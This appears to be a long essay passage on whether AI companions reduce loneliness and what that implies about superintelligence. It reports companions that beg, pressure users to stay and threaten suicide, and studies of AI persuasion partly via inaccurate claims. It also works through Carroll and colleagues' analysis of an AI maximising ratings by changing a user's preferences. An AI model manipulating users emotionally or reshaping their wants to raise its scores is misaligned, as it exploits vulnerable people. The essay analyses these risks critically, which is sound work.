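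These relationships rarely ended. People kept documents recording their companion's personality and their history together, and used them to restore it, some of them on another company's model. They had come to think of the companion as a set of traits that could survive a change of model. This effort is hard to reconcile with Hwang and colleagues' result, unless people take more than three weeks to care which chatbot they have.

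None of the 13 people Lee and colleagues interviewed had set out to have a romance with an AI, and several of the relationships began with job applications or creative writing. Six mentioned past trauma, and eight volunteered that they were autistic or had ADHD. Six said that the AI met emotional needs that the people around them did not, and one called it the most healing relationship of their life so far. Lee and colleagues found them through communities for people with AI companions, which are unlikely to include people who tried one and gave up. The interviews can therefore show that a companion sometimes works well, but not how often. The relationships had lasted less than ten months on average, so the interviews also can't show that a companion works for decades.

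GPT-5 was a newer model, but it was worse company for many of these users. Other users preferred it, and this difference is a small piece of evidence that people want different things from a companion, as the relationship effects in the speed-dating studies would suggest.

Some companions create the opposite problem by making it hard to leave. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion when they were between 18 and 25, and most of them also shared excerpts from their chats. The companions coaxed users to keep talking, said they needed the user's care, and pushed the relationship forward faster than the user wanted. Some started unwanted sexual conversations or begged for love. When one user suggested ending the relationship, the companion threatened suicide.

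A sample of sixteen people is too small to show how common this is. But the companions' claims to need care may be relevant to Li's guess that human texting partners did better than Sam because people feel less lonely when somebody needs them. If that guess is right, a company can meet the wish to be needed by having the companion plead for attention. Users might then feel less lonely but also less able to leave, and a loneliness score would measure only the first effect.

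### Why the results conflict

AI conversation lowered loneliness in some trials, had no effect in others and raised it in France. Differences in what the trials compared and when they measured loneliness explain much of this apparent conflict.

| Trial | AI | Length | Compared with | Loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues, 2023 | text-davinci-003 | 15 minutes | Nothing, YouTube or a stranger | Lower just after the chat, about as much as with a stranger |
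| De Freitas and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-4 | 7 days | Daily questions only | Lower just after each chat |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-4o | 14 days | A journal or a fellow student | No better than the journal |
| Fang and colleagues | GPT-4o | 4 weeks | Other ways of using the same chatbot | No significant difference |
| Fréget and colleagues | Participants' choice, early 2026 | 28 days | Life as usual | Higher |
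| Zhao and colleagues | AI assistants removed, mid-2026 | 14 days | One day without AI | Lower without AI |

The results depend heavily on the comparison group. Sitting alone for 15 minutes made people lonelier, so almost any conversation would have seemed helpful by comparison. Being paired with a fellow student is a much harder standard, and the AI did not meet it in the trial with first-year students.

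Results also depend on when researchers ask. De Freitas and colleagues got their clearest results by asking people how they felt minutes after a chat, while the researchers in the French trial asked at the end of a month. Both findings can be true of the same person. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Halina's evening chat lowers her loneliness by 6 points for three of her sixteen waking hours, or about 1 point averaged over the day. Suppose the habit also leads her to drop a weekly dinner with her cousin, which makes her 2 points lonelier all the time. Overall, she is about 1 point lonelier, but anyone who measured her loneliness just before and after each chat would find a 6-point drop every evening.

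The results may also depend on who takes part. First-year students have hundreds of potential friends within walking distance, so they may give up more by spending an hour with a chatbot than a housebound widow would. People assigned to use AI in a trial also differ from people who seek it out. None of these trials recruited mainly severely isolated people and compared an AI with the life they would otherwise have had, though the question matters most for them.

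The averages can also hide differences between people, which are what the dispute is about. Imagine a trial in which 30 people in every 100 are like Halina and become half a standard deviation less lonely, while the other 70 become a quarter of a standard deviation lonelier. Average loneliness would rise by 0.025 standard deviations, which even the French trial would probably miss. The published result would be no effect, although the companion had helped nearly a third of the participants a great deal. To find those people, researchers would have to give each person the companion and take it away several times, and see whose loneliness fell each time they got it back. That would take a long time, and it would be unkind if people became attached.

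### Which findings better models could change

Most of the AI systems in these trials are old by the standards of late 2026. De Freitas's first chatbot is more than three and a half years old, and the PaLM 2 answers that Kleinert and colleagues used are almost three years old. The first-year students and Fang's participants talked to GPT-4o, which OpenAI replaced in August 2025. Only the French trial and the trial that took away participants' access to AI used something close to current systems, and their results are the least favourable to AI.

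So outdated technology can't be the whole reason for the disappointing results. Still, a better model could overturn some of them, most obviously the failure of Sam. De Freitas and colleagues cut loneliness four times as much by changing only a chatbot's instructions, which suggests that companions' behavior had a lot of room for improvement. Extra warmth probably wouldn't help Sam, which was already warmer than the students' human partners. A companion that remembered last month's conversations, disagreed when it had reason to and had something of its own to talk about might do better, but nobody has tested one for long enough to know.

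In Kleinert's experiment, people felt less close when the same words were labelled as written by an AI. Better writing would presumably make people feel closer under either label without narrowing the gap. But the gap was small, and smaller than the AI's lead over human strangers when people believed it was human, so an AI might become good enough company that people preferred it despite the label. The gap itself would shrink only if people changed their minds about what an AI is, either because they got used to it or because they had some reason to think it cared.

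Li's suggestion about giving something back also depends on what students believe. If they knew that even a cleverer Sam needed nothing, they might get as little from helping it as Tomas got from the crossword clue.

A more capable AI could worsen the displacement that Zhao and colleagues found. People rang their families about recipes partly because they had lost access to something quicker. The better an AI is at answering questions, the fewer reasons people have to ring, and if it is also delightful company, they lose some of their other reasons too. Zhao and colleagues want developers to build assistants that help people work and talk with each other. A very capable AI could presumably do this well, for example by noticing that Halina hadn't seen her cousin for a month and suggesting dinner. A trial could test whether this would leave her more or less lonely than having no AI, but none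 of these trials gave people an AI that tried to bring them together with others.

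## What the dispute implies about the powers of a superintelligence

Barnett suspects that people who doubt AI friendship are really doubting what AI can do. If he is right, they should change their minds as AI improves, and anyone who expects a superintelligence should expect it to make an excellent friend. Conversely, if no AI could ever meet Halina's needs, perhaps a superintelligence would be less powerful than people hope or fear.

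Whether either inference works depends on what the doubter has in mind. Most doubts about AI friends are of four kinds:

- The AI has too little skill. It misreads moods, tells bad jokes or brings up the wrong memory.
- It has too little information, because the person has never mentioned what matters or because the important thing hasn't happened yet.
- Its feedback is too slow. A friendship can take years to go wrong, and nobody can learn from a result before it arrives.
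- It is the wrong kind of partner, because it doesn't care, doesn't need anything, or isn't the person somebody misses.

You can usually tell these doubts apart by asking the doubter to imagine an AI that says and does exactly the right thing for forty years. If that would satisfy them, Barnett has described them fairly. Klingsheim and Prvulovich would still say that the AI wasn't a friend.

### Skill and information

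A superintelligence would, almost by definition, be socially skilled, so someone who dislikes AI companions only because theirs is tactless should expect to like a superintelligent one.

A lack of information is harder to overcome, but a superintelligence could notice more in the same facts, and it could ask for better ones, as Hennessey's interviewers did.

Interviews can't reveal what will happen next year, though. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* explains why greater intelligence has limited ability to predict chaotic systems, in which tiny uncertainties grow until a forecast is useless. Every instrument has finite precision, and every calculation leaves something out. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, measuring the starting point a thousand times more precisely adds only about ten days of useful forecasting, because ten doublings multiply an error by about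 a thousand. A million times the precision adds about twenty days. A person's life is probably chaotic in some ways. Whether Halina's brother went near the water that day may have depended on a phone call that ran five minutes long.

A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* didn't think this put a useful limit on a superintelligence. People cope with the weather both by forecasting it and by preparing for whatever comes. A good pinball player can't predict the ball's path for long either, but she keeps it in the parts of the table where she can control it. An AI friend could do something similar. It couldn't know that Halina's brother would drown, but it could have encouraged her for years to stay close to her cousin, so that she had somewhere to stay whatever happened.

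### Whether people are already near the limit

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that some tasks have a high irreducible error and that "human performance is essentially near that limit". They accept that computers are far better than people at chess. But they predicted that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

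If the best human persuaders are already close to the limit of what is possible, something similar might be true of friendship, which also depends on how another person reacts. The best human listeners might already be about as good as anything could be.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* accepts that some error is irreducible but argues that there is no reason why the limit should be at the human level. The fastest human runs at 25 miles an hour, but that doesn't mean nothing can go faster. In 1980, professional pundits would have seemed to mark the limit of forecasting. Psychologists later found "superforecasters", who predict far better than pundits, and teams of them with software did better still.

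*AI is not normal technology*, an essay from May 2026, recounts that the chess master David Levy won a 1968 bet that no computer would beat him within ten years. In 1996 he predicted that Garry Kasparov would beat IBM's Deep Blue 6–0. Kasparov won 4–2, then lost the rematch a year later. The essay also reports that people's accuracy in predicting the shapes of proteins had levelled off at about 40% before AI reached about 90%.

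These examples show that people can mistake their own limits for laws of nature, but they are also the examples that critics would choose, and other limits have held. Nobody can predict whether it will rain in Warsaw on a given afternoon next spring, and better computers have hardly helped.

Narayanan and Kapoor's own two test cases have had different results so far. In forecasting, AI has caught up with the best people without clearly passing them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, although the human predictions it used for comparison dated from 2024. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, from the same month, also describes humans and AIs as statistically tied. It argues that if AI forecasting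 levels off near the best humans over the next year or two, there may be something special about the human level, but if it keeps improving, we should expect AI to keep improving at other skills too.

AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* argues that forecasting is a bad test of superintelligence because most of what people want to forecast is nearly as noisy as next month's weather. If the better of two teams wins 60% of the time, no amount of thought will predict the winner much better than always picking that team. A machine that can't beat people at a board game of pure luck might still beat them at everything that takes skill.

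The evidence on persuasion has gone against Narayanan and Kapoor. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI that was trying to persuade them, and then rated it again. The discussions lasted a median of 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

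| Who did the persuading | Shift compared with the control group, in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after training against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI | 13.9 |

The researchers paid the debaters to prepare, let them choose the issues and offered £1,000 to the best of them. In the experiments that included the debaters, none of the 275 human persuaders had an estimated effect as large as the AI's.

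Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was about getting people to act against their own interests, which is different from changing their minds about a policy. The closest test was an experiment in which participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers, whose firm had spent seven years raising money for that charity, increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, while the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. Giving an extra 21 pence to a children's charity is only mildly against a person's interests, so the harder half of the prediction remains open.

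The argument that somebody will always surpass the current best is more complicated for friendship than for running, because nobody is the world's best friend in the way that somebody is its fastest runner. Much of how well two people get on depends on the pair, so a woman who is a wonderful friend to Halina might bore Tomas. This makes it hard to say what the human limit would be. It also gives an AI that can behave differently with each person more room to improve on human friends than a runner has to improve on a world record.

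Narayanan and Kapoor also argue, in a later guide to AI as Normal Technology, that many limits on an AI's power lie outside the system, so it can't overcome them by improving its own design. This argument doesn't depend on human performance. An AI friend faces such limits because Halina decides whether to open the app and has only so many hours in her evenings.

### Proofs and friendships

AI has become extremely good at mathematics in 2026. AGI Friday wrote in July that new models were quickly surpassing the best humans at much of it, and *AI is not normal technology* mentions an OpenAI model that disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry, the study of arrangements of points, lines and shapes. Although most people find mathematics harder than friendship, an AI that excels at mathematics may not soon be good at friendship.

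But mathematics has an advantage unrelated to its difficulty. A computer program can immediately check every step of a proof written in a suitable formal language. If each of an AI's attempts at a theorem has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, 5,000 attempts give it a better than 99% chance of at least one correct proof. It can discard the failed attempts, which have harmed nobody.

If an AI's way of being a friend succeeded once in a thousand tries, the other 999 would leave people lonely. Each try would take years of somebody's life, and no program could check the result on the first evening.

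Persuasion falls between the two, because a researcher can measure it in 15 minutes. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, used 56,283 conversations to train a model that predicted how much each reply would change a person's mind. The persuading AI then wrote at least a dozen replies at every turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This made open-source models about 2.3 points more persuasive. To train a companion for long-term well-being in the same way, a company would want data on tens of thousands of friendships that it had followed for years.

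Quick feedback can also reward the wrong thing. When Hackenburg and Wagner's team contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A developer who trained only on the immediate score would have optimised for an effect that mostly disappears. In the loneliness trials, there was a similar gap between how people felt just after a chat and how they felt a month later.

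Greater intelligence should help with slow feedback, but people disagree about how much. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that learning about people and societies requires experiments on them, which nobody should rush. AI Futures Project replies that this assumes future AIs will need as much data as today's. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, but a teenager learns to drive in a few months, so the delay came from how the cars' software learned, not from the roads. ChatGPT already has hundreds of millions of conversations a day, and a system that learned as efficiently as a perceptive human might learn a lot from them.

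A superintelligence could learn to recognise early signs of slow harm, such as a user no longer mentioning her cousin. But someone must first find out which signs predict the harm, which means waiting for it to develop at least once. Records of human friendships would give a superintelligence a head start, but no one has yet relied on an AI for thirty years.

### When the doubt is about the partner

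People can accept everything the optimists say about an AI's abilities and still think it is the wrong kind of partner, as Cheong did when she refused to let Brad marry Amer.

Noema's *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* recounts a similar misunderstanding between the essayist and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who defines superhuman AI as a system that outperforms humans on "a vast array of tasks". While they were arguing, the essayist realised that they disagreed about people rather than machines, and specifically about whether a list of tasks describes what people can do.

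Barnett's charge has the same problem, because Barnett treats being a friend as a task. Greater intelligence might not resolve the objection of someone who thinks friendship is something else.

A superintelligence couldn't be Halina's brother, for instance, but it also couldn't be the first person to climb Everest, and nobody would call that a weakness. We can't tell whether it could design a new drug, run a company or win a war from the fact that it can't be her brother.

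The backwards inference fails for this kind of doubt. It works somewhat better for doubts about information and feedback, because a lack of either would also limit a superintelligence in other fields. If it can't know how one marriage will turn out, it probably can't know how an election twelve years from now will turn out, though that doesn't mean it can't influence either outcome.

### Whether being hard to predict protects people

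The better anyone understands what you need, the better they can help you or take advantage of you. Suppose an AI learns that Tomas can't bear to be alone for the hour after a panic attack. It could keep him company for that hour, or it could offer him a more expensive subscription while he is vulnerable.

If people's needs are too particular for an AI to predict, it would have trouble befriending people, but reassuringly, it might also have trouble manipulating and exploiting them.

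The consolation is weak, because someone who wants to influence people usually doesn't need to understand any particular one of them. If a message gets 3% of its readers to upgrade, a company that sends it to a million users will get about 30,000 upgrades, even if it can't tell in advance whether Tomas will be one of them. A friend of Tomas has to know what will help him in particular, because helping other people does nothing for him.

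Someone who wants to manipulate one particular person can keep trying. If a manipulative request has a 2% chance of working on any given evening, and the evenings are independent, the chance that it works at least once in a hundred evenings is about 87%. One success may be enough to get the money or the password. A friend, by contrast, has to respond well far more often than once in a hundred evenings.

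In research on AI persuasion, too, the methods that work are mostly impersonal. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues had 76,977 people in Britain talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. They tried three ways of personalising the argument, using information such as the person's age, party and own explanation of their view. Personalising added an average of 0.43 points to the change in opinion, and none of the three methods added more than one point. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence raised its effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. Prompts based on psychological techniques, such as reframing an issue in terms of the listener's moral values, sometimes did worse than just telling the model to be persuasive.

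AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) describes experiments in four countries that led to much the same conclusion. In many cases, chatbots moved opposition voters' preferences by ten points or more. They did this by making many claims for their side, some of them inaccurate, rather than through skilled psychological manipulation.

The later contest with trained debaters suggests that the AI had an advantage because it wrote more. It averaged 294 words a reply with almost no delay, while the debaters averaged 54 words after about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims in a conversation instead of 37, and it lost its advantage over the debaters. People also couldn't tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and found both about equally persuasive.

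*AI is not normal technology* mentions a 2025 experiment in which GPT-4, given personal information about its opponents, was more persuasive than humans in most one-on-one debates. This result doesn't show how much the personal information helped, because an AI can be more persuasive than a person for many reasons. Measuring that requires comparing the same AI with and without the information, as Hackenburg and Tappin's team did.

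Knowing someone well could still give an AI power over them. The AIs in the 2025 experiments had only about a paragraph of information about each person, and they argued about topics such as government policy. Halina's companion has thousands of hours of conversation with her, and the subject would be her own life. The persuaders in the experiments were also strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that much persuasion by text happens between people who know each other, and that relationships can make such messages unusually effective. A companion that says it would be hurt if Halina left has a kind of influence that an AI arguing about tax policy lacks, and Chen and Hiniker's interviews suggest that some companions already use it.

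Being unpredictable protects people a little, most of all when someone needs a particular person to do a particular thing on the first try. An AI that had to get a certain official to sign a document on Thursday couldn't rely on what works for people on average. It also helps that persuasion fades, since most of the shift had disappeared within ten months. But an AI companion talks to its user every evening, so it could repeat a message as often as it needed to.

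### Knowing what someone needs and wanting to provide it

People sometimes argue that a superintelligence would be safe because it would be clever enough to understand what we want. By this argument, if it knew that Halina needed friends, it would have no reason to keep her at home.

A superintelligence could understand a person's needs and still act against them if its goals gave it no reason to stop. A confidence trickster may understand a widow's loneliness better than her children do, and use that understanding to exploit her. Similarly, an AI that a company had trained to maximise subscriptions could write an accurate and moving essay on why Halina should cancel hers, and then persuade her to renew. The AI need not be stupid or malicious to do this. It would use its knowledge of her needs to predict the effects of its actions, and choose between them according to its goals.

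The developers might not be able to fix this by telling the finished system to do what they really meant. It would certainly understand the instruction, but whether it obeyed would depend on the goals it already had. If those goals were only about subscriptions, it would treat the instruction as one more fact about what its developers want. The developers therefore have to get the goal roughly right earlier, while the system is still learning and understands Halina less well than it eventually will. They also have to rely on their own, even more limited, understanding of what is good for her.

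Developers may still be able to train an AI to care about what people need. If they succeed, a superintelligence's understanding would be an enormous advantage, because it could work out many things the developers never thought of. But understanding what people need won't make it care about them. Proving that a superintelligence could know exactly what Tomas needs shows that it could be a wonderful companion or an extremely effective predator, but gives no reason to expect one more than the other.

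### Changing the need instead of meeting it

An AI whose goal is to keep people satisfied could do so by giving them what they want or by changing what they want to match what it provides. So this goal may not be much safer than the goal of selling subscriptions.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues study this problem mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). Developers usually train an AI with a single reward function, a fixed rule that scores each of its actions. Carroll and colleagues instead use a different reward function for each state of mind the person might be in, and the AI's actions can change the person's state of mind. The same action can then score high by the person's standards today and low by their standards last year.

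Their simplest example is about Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If the AI shows him some anyway, he hates it, and the AI scores −100. But the experience turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so he likes every one he sees after that, and the AI scores +100 each time. Leaving him alone scores 0. Converting Bob gives a total of 0 after two steps and +100 after three. If the AI adds up how Bob feels at each moment and plans at least three steps ahead, it always does best by converting him.

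A companion that convinced Tomas he was a solitary type would be doing something similar. Suppose, with invented numbers, that he rates each week from 0 to 10 and the AI tries to maximize the total. If it helps him to see people, which he finds difficult but wants to do, he gives each week a 6. If it spends ten weeks persuading him that he is happier without people, he is uneasy and gives each of those weeks a 3. After that, he wants little except the AI and gives every week a 9.

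Over a year, helping Tomas scores 52 × 6 = 312, while changing him scores 10 × 3 + 42 × 9 = 408. The AI could prefer changing him without disliking him or lying about his ratings.

More generally, if helping scores *h* a week, and persuading takes *k* weeks at a score of *p* and leads to weeks that score *q*, then changing the person wins after

k × (q − p) ÷ (q − h)

weeks, as long as *q* is higher than *h*. For Tomas, this is 10 × 6 ÷ 3 = 20 weeks. An AI that a company judged on three months' ratings would help him, and one that it judged on a year's would change him.

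More intelligence could tip this calculation either way. If the AI were persuasive enough to change Tomas in two weeks instead of ten, changing him would come out ahead after only four weeks. But if it were so good at helping him that he rated those weeks 8 instead of 6, changing him in ten weeks wouldn't come out ahead until week 60. So a superintelligence wouldn't necessarily have a stronger incentive to manipulate than a weaker AI would. That depends on whether its skill at changing people grows faster than its skill at helping them, and persuasion is much easier to train.

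You could try to remove the temptation by choosing whose opinion counts. Suppose Tomas as he is now would rate a week with only the AI for company at 2. The changed Tomas would rate a week of awkward dinners at 4 and his own weeks at 9, and he would be grateful for the persuasion.

| Who scores the year | The AI helps Tomas see people | The AI talks him out of wanting to |
|---|---|---|
| Tomas in each week, as he then feels | 312 | 408 |
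| Tomas as he was at the start | 312 | 114 |
| Tomas as he would be after the change | 208 | 468 |

Carroll and colleagues think recommendation systems that learn from clicks come closest to scoring each moment by how the person feels at the time. They liken the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings to scoring everything by the person's view at the end, which gives the AI even more reason to influence people.

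Scoring by the original Tomas's preferences also has problems. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that learns what a man called Charlie wants while he still approves of his unhealthy habits of thought. It would keep encouraging those habits, even if he would later have come to question them. They also borrow an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about someone whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. An AI that kept serving his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, miserable.

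They compare eight such rules, and each one either rewards the AI for influence that people wouldn't want or makes it too cautious to be much use. One of the cautious rules allows the AI to act only if every version of the person would find the result at least as good as having no AI. This rule would stop the AI from turning Tomas against company, but it might also stop the AI from taking him to dinner, if the version of him who wanted to be alone would rather have had no AI than go.

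Making the AI plan only a short way ahead doesn't solve the problem either. It stops the AI from spending ten weeks changing Tomas, but also from taking slow harm into account. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which a system that looks only one step ahead will always choose because it gets more attention today, even though it makes people trust the recommendations less later.

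A rule against changing people at all would rule out much of what is good about friendship. Kaj Sotala hoped that a patient AI could teach insecure people to expect kindness, which would change what they need from everybody else. Carroll and colleagues note that a different story with the same mathematics can make the influence seem desirable. Suppose Tomas is terrified of crowds, and the AI spends ten weeks coaxing him onto buses and into cafés. He hates those weeks and gives them a 3, but then the fear lifts and he gives every week a 9. At the start, he would have rated a life full of crowds at 2. The totals are the same as before, but most people would call this version treatment and the earlier one manipulation.
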